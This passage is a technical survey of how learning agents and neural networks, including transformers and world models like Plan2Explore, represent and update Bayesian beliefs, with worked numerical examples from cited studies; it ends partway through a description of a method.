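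*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling for slot machines after a 1933 paper, is simpler still. The agent draws one model from its posterior, acts as if it were true, updates and draws again. A p drawn from the uniform prior exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45, so the agent starts with the unknown machine 45% of the time. Its expected total is 1.074, less than the 1.10 it would earn by never exploring. The method ignores how many pulls remain and may try the unknown machine even on the last one. It does better over many pulls, when there is time to use what it learns.

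*Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) identifies a problem that more time doesn't solve. An agent that samples from its posterior acts as if it knew which world it was in, so it never takes an action whose only benefit is information, such as asking a question or consulting a map. Suppose a technician offers to reveal p before the first pull if the agent gives up 0.1 points. With the uniform prior, an agent that knows p expects 1.30 points from the two pulls, so an agent that doesn't know p should accept. A posterior-sampling agent declines because it treats its sampled value of p as the true one, which makes the technician's information worthless to it.

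### When the prior is wrong

Bayes-optimal behaviour is optimal on average over a prior that someone has to choose. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists this choice among the main difficulties of the approach, but also sees advantages in having a prior. For example, an online shop that knows customers tend to stick to a brand can include this in the prior and then needs less data. A prior also prevents a few early observations from changing the estimates too much.

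But a confident prior can keep the agent from finding out that it is wrong. Suppose the agent starts from Beta(100,100) and the unknown machine's true p is 0.9. The prior doesn't exclude this value, and enough pulls would correct the agent's belief. Under this prior, though, the agent expects to lose 0.05 points by trying the machine once, and expects even complete knowledge of p to add only about 0.001 points per later pull. With fewer than about 40 pulls remaining, it never tries the machine and so never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

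If the prior excludes the truth, more data may not help. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the models closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is roughly how much worse a model predicts the data on average than the true probabilities do. Suppose the unknown machine pays 0.5, but the agent is certain that it pays either 0.3 or 0.6 and considers both equally likely. After 50 wins in 100 pulls, Bayes's rule makes 0.6 about 790 times as likely as 0.3, so the agent is 99.9% sure that the machine pays 0.6. It therefore prefers the unknown machine to the known one and loses 0.05 points per pull, and further pulls make it more confident. An agent that used the observed frequency of wins, 0.5, as its estimate would choose the known machine.

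Berk's theorem assumes data from a fixed source. An agent that chooses its own data can do worse, because it may avoid the actions that would expose its error. For example, if the agent were certain that the machine pays either 0.3 or 0.5, it would never play that machine.

*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) demonstrates a related failure in a small grid world. The reward is at one of two places, and the agent can make a detour to find out which. When the first place is right 90% of the time, a policy that skips the detour does well. If the odds are then reversed without retraining, its returns collapse, while a policy that makes the detour does about as well as before. In a second experiment, Galozy trained recurrent networks with even odds, then continued training them with odds of 98 to 2. The networks gradually stopped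 acting on what they had found out, though their average reward stayed stable. Skipping a long detour is reasonable if the 90% figure is right, so the failure lies in the odds the agent learned. The experiments are deliberately minimal and don't show how common the problem is in larger systems.

### Networks that learn to explore

A network can get close to Bayes-optimal exploration without anyone writing down a prior or a posterior. In *memory-based meta-learning*, the network plays many short games, each with new parameters drawn from a fixed distribution. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over all the games. The weights stay fixed within a game, so the network can adapt only through its memory. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the distribution of games maximises this same average reward. To play the two-pull game optimally, the network has to try the unknown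 machine first if its training games draw p from Beta(1,1), but stay with the known one if they draw p from Beta(100,100).

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were games with two slot machines and 20 pulls. In these games, the optimal player computes each machine's *Gittins index*, which is the payoff of an equally attractive machine whose payoff is known, and pulls the machine with the higher index. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal players and earned nearly the same rewards.

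Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the counts of wins and losses that an optimal player needs. They trained a second network to translate each memory state into such counts. When the optimal player was given these counts, its outputs closely matched the original network's. Translation in the other direction worked less well. They suspect that the memory keeps distinctions the optimal player drops, such as that between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. We can still interpret the memory as a belief, since the test that Virgo and colleagues discuss also needs a map in only one direction, from internal states to posteriors.

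But the match between states is weak evidence by itself, because untrained networks often show it too. A random recurrent network probably gives every history its own memory state, and a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from that state. The match in outputs shows that the trained network also uses the information. Mikulik and colleagues could run these comparisons only because the tasks were simple enough to solve exactly, and they warn that training may not reach the optimum in harder tasks.

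*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive framework to language models that solve mathematical problems, so that a model has a reason to switch strategies when its first attempt fails. The paper reports better results than standard reinforcement learning, with fewer tokens. This shows that the objective is useful, but not that the model computes a posterior.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested directly whether transformers that choose between slot machines based on earlier pulls are posterior samplers. In theory, they become so with unlimited capacity and training data. The first test changed the record of past pulls without changing its sufficient statistic, for example by sorting the rewards. A posterior sampler would still choose each machine with the same probability, but the standard model and two variants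 failed this test at every record length. In the second test, the two variants continued the record with their own predictions, which should have left their choice probabilities the same on average. They failed in nearly every setting, even when they earned about as much as Thompson sampling.

With 5,000 samples per test, even a small systematic deviation is detectable, so the extremely low p-values don't mean the deviations are large. Removing the models' sensitivity to order made them pass the sorting test but not the others. The results don't contradict those of Mikulik and colleagues, who measured approximate agreement. If their networks distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, they might well fail the sorting test too.

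The second test also applies only to posterior sampling. In the two-pull game, Thompson sampling picks the unknown machine with probability 0.45 on the first pull and with the same probability on the second, averaged over the outcomes. The Bayes-optimal agent picks it with probability 1 and then 0.5, so it would fail the test even though it computes the posterior exactly.

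## A transformer trained to predict sequences

The networks that learned to play slot machines had a reward to maximise, but the basic training of a language model has no reward of that kind. The model only learns to predict the next *token* (a word, part of a word or another symbol) in text that people wrote. It is usually a *transformer*, a network that processes the whole sequence so far at once. This training is an example of the unsupervised learning that the commenter under Rosas's post contrasted with Bayesian belief. Yet a short proof shows that the best possible predictor gives exactly the probabilities that a Bayesian would.

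### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *log loss* is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that comes next. With base-two logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is one bit when q = 1/2 and two bits when q = 1/4.

Let p(x | h) be the fraction of training sequences with history h that continue with token x. The network's average loss after h is

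−Σₓ p(x | h) log q(x | h) = −Σₓ p(x | h) log p(x | h) + Σₓ p(x | h) log [ p(x | h) / q(x | h) ]

The network has no influence on the first sum on the right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs p(x | h) after every history. If each sequence has a hidden cause θ, the rules of probability give

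p(x | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) p(x | θ, h)

Here p(θ | h) is the posterior over the hidden cause, and the prior is how often each cause occurs in the training data. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues note in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that this link between prediction and Bayesian inference holds under very broad conditions.

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2. Each coin produces half of the sequences. Of 1,000 sequences, about 340 begin with two heads, and 260 of those continue with a third. After two heads, the network with the lowest loss therefore gives heads a probability of 260/340 = 0.765, even though it was never told that there were two coins. A Bayesian who knows about the coins gets the same number by first working out which coin is likely. Two heads raise the probability of the first coin from 0.5 to 0.64 / (0.64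 + 0.04) = 0.941, so the probability of a third head is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765.

A network could instead assume the more likely coin is the real one and predict heads with probability 0.8. After one head, when the correct probability is 0.68, this raises the average loss by 0.058 bits. After two heads, the increase is only 0.005 bits. Training therefore strongly penalizes committing to the best guess early in the sequence, but much less once the evidence is fairly clear.

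As in the slot-machine networks, the weights stay fixed within a sequence. They hold a point estimate of the two coins' biases, so any belief about which coin is in use has to be in the *activations*, the numbers the network computes from its input. The proof covers only the outputs of a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. It doesn't show that training reaches that loss, or that the activations contain anything like a posterior.

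Experiments on this have to separate three properties, because none of them guarantees the others. An observer may be able to decode a belief from the network's activations, the belief may change with new evidence as Bayes's rule requires, and the belief may drive the network's output.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states, which we can call A, B and C after the token each state favours. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other states with probability 0.05 each. It then produces its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. Filtering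 gives these beliefs:

| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

A belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

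The transformer had four layers and a window of ten tokens. At each position it carried a vector of 64 numbers, the *residual stream*, to which every layer added its results. It trained only on the letters. Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear *probe*, which estimates each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant. The probe recovered the fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

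As with the slot-machine networks, a match would be weak evidence without controls. The fractal was absent early in training and appeared gradually as the probe's error fell. A probe fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with another's belief, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle.

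Still, Mess3 is a fairly easy case, because the belief can be calculated from a good predictor's three output probabilities. For example, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A. The activations of a good predictor therefore had to contain this information, and the additional finding is that they represent it linearly.

A second process, RRXOR, is a harder test. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal, and then starts again. An observer who knows where a triple begins can't use the first bit to predict the second, but has to remember it because the third bit depends on it. A predictor that also has to work out its place in the triple can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token.

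In this experiment, the belief geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that were useless for predicting the next token but useful later. The final layer dropped many of them because it produces the next-token prediction. A planner connected only to that layer would lose information it might need.

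The standard theorem that optimal predictors must keep such distinctions applies to recurrent networks, which have to carry everything in one internal state. A transformer can go back to earlier tokens, so the theorem doesn't imply the RRXOR result, which is evidence about what training produces. The linear form isn't necessary either, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without it. They found a representation of beliefs but acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the network uses it for Bayesian updating.

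### A recursive rule without recursion

Bayes's rule computes each belief from the previous one, but a transformer has no such loop. It moves information between positions through *attention heads*, each of which adds up contributions from earlier positions with weights that are never negative. In the first layer, each contribution can depend only on the token at the position it comes from.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what Bayesian updating becomes under this restriction. The network starts from the average belief π and adds, for each token z, the correction that this token would justify by itself:

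π + Σₛ [ P(state now | zₛ) − π ]

In one version of Mess3 that they studied, the process moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15 and produces its own letter with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. The correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step, to 0.147 and then 0.081. For a run of As, the sum compares with the exact belief as follows:

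| Tokens so far | Sum of corrections | Exact belief in state A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A, A, A | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The sum is too high because it treats each A as if the others had not occurred. With the clearer tokens and more persistent states that Shai and colleagues used, two As would give 1.29, and a probability can't exceed 1.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers and examined their activations midway through the layer, just after attention. These activations closely matched the sums of corrections, and the attention weights decayed at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which tokens had occurred. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then brought the activations close to the geometry of the exact beliefs. So the network approximates the result of Bayes's rule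 without following it step by step.

The strongest evidence is a failure that the theory explains. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.5, it never stays in the same state. Seeing an A is then evidence against state A one step later and for it two steps later, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. A single attention head can't do this because its attention weights are never negative, and transformers with one head learned the wrong geometry and predicted worse. Transformers with two heads learned the correct geometry, with the heads making opposite contributions.

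Some results remain unexplained. The match was good when a state produced its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, but worse outside that range. The token vectors at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues also don't have a full mathematical description of what the second half of the layer does.

### Which source is it?

Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, has extended it to training data that mixes several sources, so the predictor has to infer both which source is active and what state that source is in. One example uses 29 coins, with heads probabilities of 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 29/30. Suppose the active coin is fair. Before the first toss, the Bayesian prediction is 0.5, with an expected loss of one bit, the lowest possible for a fair coin. After one head, the coins that favour heads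 become more likely and the prediction rises to 0.656, which raises the expected loss on the next toss to 1.07 bits. The evidence has made the predictor worse, and it recovers only after more tosses.

Simplex also found this temporary rise in trained networks, and it was larger when training had included more coins. This supports the claim about updating with evidence from the predictions themselves, which a probe can't provide. The other coins in the training data determine a Bayesian's prior, but they shouldn't affect the predictions of a network that only estimates the current coin's bias from the tosses it has seen in the sequence.

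Simplex also trained networks on processes that take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to describe, but only a few generalised states, which use mathematics similar to that of quantum theory. The networks' activations matched the generalised states. Like the predictive states in the tiger problem, these contain everything needed to predict future tokens, but they are not probabilities of hidden causes.

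### A language model that reads numbers

Each of these networks was tested on the same process it was trained on. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead used an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, for example with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number were close to the true distribution.

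As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve. A linear probe distinguished nine means in this range with a held-out accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last.

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the activations in the last layer. They took the average difference between the activations for a mean of 700 and those for a mean of 300, and added half of it to the activations for 300. This moved the output's mean towards 500 but made its spread much too large, because the activations for different means lie on a curve and the midpoint of a straight line between two of them falls off it. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean shifted and the spread stayed near 100. This selective change is more informative than the fact that the output changed at all, since last-layer activations feed almost directly into the output.

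Sarfati and colleagues describe these activations as encoding a posterior, but the evidence doesn't quite establish that. A posterior over the mean includes the observer's uncertainty about it. If the standard deviation of the numbers is 100, that uncertainty is about 10 after 100 numbers and 3 after 1,000. But the standard deviation of the prediction for the next number falls only from 100.5 to 100.05. A model that kept only point estimates of the mean and standard deviation would therefore make almost the same predictions and could produce the same curves.

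In another experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adapted quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wide spread as uncertainty about what the data represent, but a running average would behave similarly. If a tenth of the numbers in its window still came from before the jump, the window's mean would already be 660, while its standard deviation would be 156 instead of 100.

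### The martingale test

A more direct test uses data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Statisticians call such data *exchangeable*. A Bayesian who regards the tosses as exchangeable must give the next toss and any later toss the same probability of heads, as long as no new evidence comes in. In the two-coin example, the third toss after two heads has probability 0.765. To find the probability for the fourth, we average over the third. Another head would raise the prediction to 0.791, and a tail would lower it to 0.680:

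0.765 × 0.791 + 0.235 × 0.680 = 0.765

This is the *martingale property*. A predictor that lacks it changes its forecast, on average, just by imagining data.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models continue a sequence as a Bayesian would, using Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4. They showed the models a series of coin tosses, had them continue it many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 tosses, continuations 25 tosses long were mostly within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations 100 tosses long fell outside that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from Bayesian behavior in the main test.

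Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty fell as the data grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that language models learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

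Part of the drift could simply come from the model losing track of the task. If the chance of this is 1% at each token, it happens in 22% of 25-token continuations and 63% of 100-token ones. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem, so they kept the continuations short and removed outliers.

The conclusion also depends on what the Bayesian assumes. A Bayesian who thinks that the coin might change over time would fail the test too, because she doesn't regard the tosses as exchangeable. Language models learn mostly from text, where order matters a great deal, and that is some reason for them not to treat a list of zeros and ones as coin tosses. The proof about log loss guarantees Bayesian predictions only for the training distribution. The tested models are also several generations old.

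This defence doesn't work for the transformers that Chen, Du and colleagues tested. Those models had trained on slot machines and still failed exact tests of posterior sampling, though perhaps by small margins. Training on sequences therefore seems to produce approximately Bayesian predictions in small settings that the training data covers well, and less reliable predictions elsewhere.

| Evidence | Can an observer decode the belief? | Does it change as Bayes's rule requires? | Does it drive the output? |
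|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | yes, with a linear probe | matches exact beliefs for sequences of up to ten tokens | no intervention |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | yes | approximately, in two stages | predictions suffer when one head is too few |
| Simplex, 29 coins | not the point of this test | loss rises and falls as predicted | the test measures the output itself |
| Sarfati and colleagues | yes, for the mean | adapts, but a point estimate could do the same | yes, in the last layer |
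| Falck and colleagues | not examined | often not, for long series and bell curves | the test measures the output itself |

### When the predictor starts to act

Even a perfect predictor can make mistakes once it produces part of the sequence itself. Ortega and colleagues show this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network then learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

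This works perfectly for prediction. When the record shows that the expert has opened box 1, the network correctly predicts a prize with probability one. When the network has to choose a box itself, it imitates the expert, who opens each box half of the time, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In every record that begins with box 1, a prize comes next, so the network again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is now one half.

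The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The network's choice is no such evidence. A correct belief must treat the network's own action as an *intervention*, something it imposed on the situation from outside. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(a), and the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

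where θ is the hidden cause, a the action and o the observation that follows. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were the case. The filtering formula for POMDPs has no such factor. It uses the action to select the right dynamics and learns only from what the agent then observes.

Including the factor can waste the evidence or even reverse its effect. Another example by Ortega and colleagues has five slot machines, of which the best pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an agent that imitates the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08, but if the agent counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33. Each play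 of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, while a loss divides them by only three, so a long losing streak on machine 3 would make the agent more and more certain that it was the best.

Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 rounds with each method. Two of the three agents that conditioned on their own actions got stuck on a wrong machine, one of them winning only five of its 20 rounds. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions found the best machine. Six games are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

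A language model faces the same problem when its own words become part of the text it continues from. In its training data, someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. If the model writes this sentence by chance, the text now contains a claim that seems to come from someone who has seen the menu. The problem disappears if the model can see everything the writers of its training data saw, and it is small if the observations soon reveal the hidden cause.

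More records of the expert don't help. Suppose there were a second game in which a magician puts the prize into whichever box somebody opens. The expert's records would be the same in both games, with a prize in every opened box. But an uninformed player wins half of the time in the first game and always in the second. Two networks could both have zero log loss on the prize and be right about different games. The records can't determine what an action causes without assumptions about why the expert acted.

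Ortega and colleagues suggest a different form of training. The network chooses an action, the expert then reveals what it would have done, and the network's loss depends on the probability it had given to the expert's action. The network's own choice stays in the sequence, so the network learns to predict what the expert would do after the network's own earlier choices. This requires an expert to be present during training, so stored records aren't enough.

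### What low log loss leaves open for control

A predictor chooses which probabilities to report, and we can treat log loss as the negative of a reward for that choice. In this narrow task, a belief about the hidden cause explains an optimal predictor's reports, as the decision-theoretic definition requires. This does not establish whether the same belief would be good enough for other choices, even when no hidden cause influenced the actions in the data.

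Log loss weighs errors differently from most rewards. Take the tiger problem with one action left, and suppose the correct probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.88, but the network's activations correspond to 0.92. The network then predicts that the next sound will come from the left with probability 0.794 instead of 0.766, which raises its expected log loss by about 0.003 bits. A planner that uses 0.92 opens the right-hand door, because the threshold for opening it is 0.90. Listening would have scored 2.2 points more on average.

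A planner also needs to know how the belief will change after each action it is considering. The transformers trained on Mess3 can't provide this, because the process has no actions. Their activations show which state the process is probably in and what it will do if nobody intervenes.

Even if the records include actions, log loss doesn't measure the accuracy of predictions about actions that never occur in them. If the parcel robot's training data come from drivers who avoided the door to the staircase, the network can predict anything for that door without increasing its loss. A planner might then choose the staircase because the prediction there is too optimistic. To correct the prediction, the robot needs data from trips through that door, which the drivers would not have made.

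## Neural world models learned by exploration

An agent that collects its own data can try the doors that the drivers avoided. But the exploration algorithms with guarantees count visits to individual states or rely on known features, and neither is practical for a robot that sees its building through a camera. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and the robot will almost never see the same image twice. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes Plan2Explore, an agent that learns to predict such images with neural networks. Like the agents in reward-free exploration, it first explores without a reward and then plans for tasks it learns about later, but there is no proof that it will succeed.

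### A filter that has to be learned

Plan2Explore uses the world model of Dreamer, an agent that practises inside its own model's predictions. A single image doesn't show everything that matters, such as how fast something is moving, so the model carries information from step to step. It has a *deterministic memory* m, the internal state of a recurrent network, and a *stochastic latent* z, a list of numbers that the model draws from a probability distribution. Each step has four parts:

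1. The model computes the new memory from the old memory, the last latent and the last action.
2. From the memory alone, it predicts a distribution for the new latent, p(z | m).
3. When the image o arrives, the model computes a corrected distribution, q(z | m, o), and draws z from it.
4. A decoder network reconstructs the image from m and z.

The second and third parts correspond to the prediction and the correction in a Kalman filter, and the distributions here are Gaussian too. But an engineer gives the Kalman filter its equations, while training has to find the dynamics, the meaning of the latent and the correction rule all at once. It does so by maximising the following quantity, summed over all steps:

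E[ log p(o | m, z) ] − KL( q(z | m, o) ‖ p(z | m) )

The expectation is over draws of z from q. The first term is large if the decoder reconstructs the images well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises latents that the model could not have predicted without the image. The sum is called a *variational bound* because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the images. Computing that log-probability would require summing over every possible sequence of latents.

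To learn a policy, the agent runs the model forward without images and trains on the imagined sequences of latents. This takes little enough compute that the agent can generate thousands of sequences in parallel.

### Exploring by disagreement

To explore, the agent needs a measure of what its model hasn't learned yet. Sekar and colleagues train an *ensemble* of five small networks alongside the world model. Each network uses the current latent state and an action to predict the features that the world model will extract from the next image. The networks start from different random weights and are trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions differ in situations the agent has rarely encountered. The variance of these predictions is the agent's reward while it explores.

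Suppose the networks predict only whether the robot ends up in room B, coded as 1, or room C, coded as 0. For a door the robot has never tried, they might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.075. After many trips over the ramp, which ends in B three times in four, all five predict about 0.75 and the variance is close to zero. The squared prediction error stays high, averaging 0.19, because more data can't make the outcome of a single trip predictable. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would therefore keep driving over the ramp, while Plan2Explore would get almost no reward for doing so.

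The agent also plans several steps ahead to find situations where its models' predictions disagree. It trains its exploration policy on experience simulated by its world model, so it can head for places it has never visited. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, Plan2Explore scored 784 points, while a variant that looked only one step beyond its recorded data scored 9.

Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from the expected *information gain*, the amount that the next observation would reveal about the true parameters w of the dynamics:

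I(next; w) = H(next) − H(next | w)

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. The second term is constant here because all the networks use the same noise level. The first term grows as the predictions move apart, and the variance is a rough substitute for it. If one of five equally likely networks is right, an observation can provide at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits about which one, but the variance can grow without limit.

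### Scores with and without a reward

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 control tasks with simulated bodies, in which an episode earns at most 1,000 points. All the agents used Dreamer's world model but differed in how they collected data. In the first test, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps and then had to solve each task without any further contact with the environment. The second test used eight of the tasks, and the agents explored for one million steps and then practiced with the reward for 150,000 steps. Dreamer itself received the reward from the start in both tests.

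| Agent | Average on 20 tasks, no practice | Average on 8 tasks, some practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Reward for prediction errors | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore's average score is 19% lower than Dreamer's, so the abstract's claim that it "almost matches" Dreamer is generous. Plan2Explore scored 183 points to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged body walk, though it did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop (433 to 337). Exploring with random actions led to higher scores than Plan2Explore's on four of the 20 tasks, so seeking novelty isn't always the best way to collect useful data. Each result comes from only three training runs.

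Another experiment tested whether a world model works for tasks it wasn't trained for. Sekar and colleagues took a Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to make the cheetah run forwards, and had it plan how to run backwards and flip in either direction. It did about as well as an agent with random data. Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks. It had the same kind of model as the Dreamer agent, but its data covered more than one way of moving.

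Researchers still use disagreement in this way, though not always for the same purpose. In *InDRiVE* (2025), a driving agent trains a world model without a reward by seeking situations where its predictors disagree. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) instead measures disagreement about predicted *rewards* and adds it to the task reward with an adjustable weight. Its agent seeks uncertainty only where it is relevant to the task, so it is closer to the agent with two slot machines than to a reward-free explorer. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), the world model helps a robot decide what to look at, and the main measure of success is how well a separate vision model reconstructs unseen images.

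### Where the belief could be

The weights of the world model are a point estimate of the dynamics. The ensemble is closer to a posterior over models, and Sekar and colleagues write it as a distribution that gives each of the five networks a probability of one fifth. But these probabilities never change, however well or badly a network predicts. Training changes only the networks' weights, so the spread of the ensemble depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. If all five networks extrapolate in the same way, their predictions agree even for a room that the robot has never entered. An exact posterior, such as the one for the slot machines, would still be wide there unless the prior was already narrow.

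The task planner doesn't receive the ensemble. The exploration phase returns only the recorded data and the world model, and the agent then practises in this model as if it were correct. As in the method of Chen, Hu and colleagues, uncertainty about the dynamics guides exploration but not planning.

The latent distribution q is a better candidate, since its role is to represent the present state given everything seen so far. Sekar and colleagues warn that latent states are not the true states of the environment, but an agent can still have beliefs about the states of its own model. However, q only approximates the posterior in that model, and only the variational bound keeps it accurate.

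### What a good bound leaves open

The tiger problem shows what the bound measures. Let the latent be the tiger's position, and suppose the model is correct and the agent has heard one sound from the left. The model gives this sound a probability of one half, so its log-probability is −1 bit. If q puts a probability of 0.85 on "left", as Bayes's rule requires, the bound is −1 bit as well. If q puts 0.70 on "left", the bound is −1.10 bits. For a single observation,

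log p(o) − bound = KL( q(z | o) ‖ p(z | o) )

so the bound falls short by exactly the divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one. In a large model, however, we can compute the bound but not the two terms on either side of it, so we can't tell how much of a given score is due to an inaccurate q. An error of 0.10 bits would also disappear among the errors in 12,288 pixel values, even if it decided which door the agent opens.

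The shape of q can make a large error unavoidable. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be three metres west or three metres east of the lift, give or take half a metre. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance adds about eight bits to the training loss, because it puts most of its probability where the robot can't be. A narrow Gaussian around the eastern position adds only one bit, so training favours it. A robot that uses this q to reach the lift drives three metres west, and is then as likely to be six metres from the lift as next to it.

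Training over several steps can also make q overconfident. The tiger doesn't move, so if the model draws "left" after the first sound, it has to keep "left" for the rest of the round, and the bound also depends on how well this draw predicts the later sounds. In a round with two sounds, the bound is highest if q puts 0.93 on "left" after the first one, and in a round with five, 0.994. The correct posterior is 0.85 in both cases, and the model itself is exactly right.

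A trained model can avoid this problem by using its latent to store the counter n, because nothing ties the latent to the tiger. Once the agent has heard a sound, it knows n for certain, so q has no spread, matches the true posterior exactly and allows the bound to reach its maximum. The model's predictions of later values of n then carry the uncertainty. The *value* of the latent encodes the agent's belief about the tiger, so an observer who looked only at the spread of q would wrongly conclude that the agent had no doubts.

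Storing n is also better for planning. Dreamer's policy receives the memory and a single draw of the latent. A draw of "left" is no better than a best guess unless the memory supplies the missing information, whereas n is sufficient. But the variational bound doesn't determine which of the two arrangements training will produce.

### Learning the update with the true state at hand

A simulator makes the true state available during training, and two groups use it to teach an agent what to believe. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) object that ordinary recurrent memories are not guaranteed to keep the information the best policy needs, and that many methods assume simple beliefs such as Gaussians. Their agent learns a model of the environment, a belief update and a policy in turn.

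The update is a network that takes the present belief, the action and the new observation and returns the next belief. It is trained only to match the result that Bayes's rule gives in the learned model. A *Wasserstein distance* measures the gap between the two as the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as probability times distance moved. For example, moving a probability of 0.10 to a room ten metres away adds one metre. This distance is hard to compute, so training minimises an easier substitute. The network can represent beliefs with several peaks, and the policy receives the parameters of the whole distribution instead of a single draw.

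This is close to the separation principle, but with learned parts. Avalos and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the learned model behaves much like the real environment and the beliefs are suitable for estimating future rewards. They consider such guarantees at least as important as high scores. However, the agent must see the true state throughout training, which is easy in a simulator but requires extra sensors in a real building.

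Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, also rely on the true state, but their agent doesn't imitate Bayes's rule step by step. In their example game, one of three boxes contains a reward of 1. Asking a sphinx which box it is reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, and the answer is visible for only one step. An agent that asks and remembers the answer earns 0.8, while one that guesses earns 0.33 on average.

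The agent, called Believer, trains in three phases on data that include the true states:

1. It learns an encoding of the state that keeps what matters for rewards and what the agent can't see anyway. In the sphinx game, this is the number of the correct box.
2. It learns to predict this encoding from the history of observations and actions. The result is a set of samples. If the agent hasn't asked the sphinx, the samples should be spread over all three boxes.
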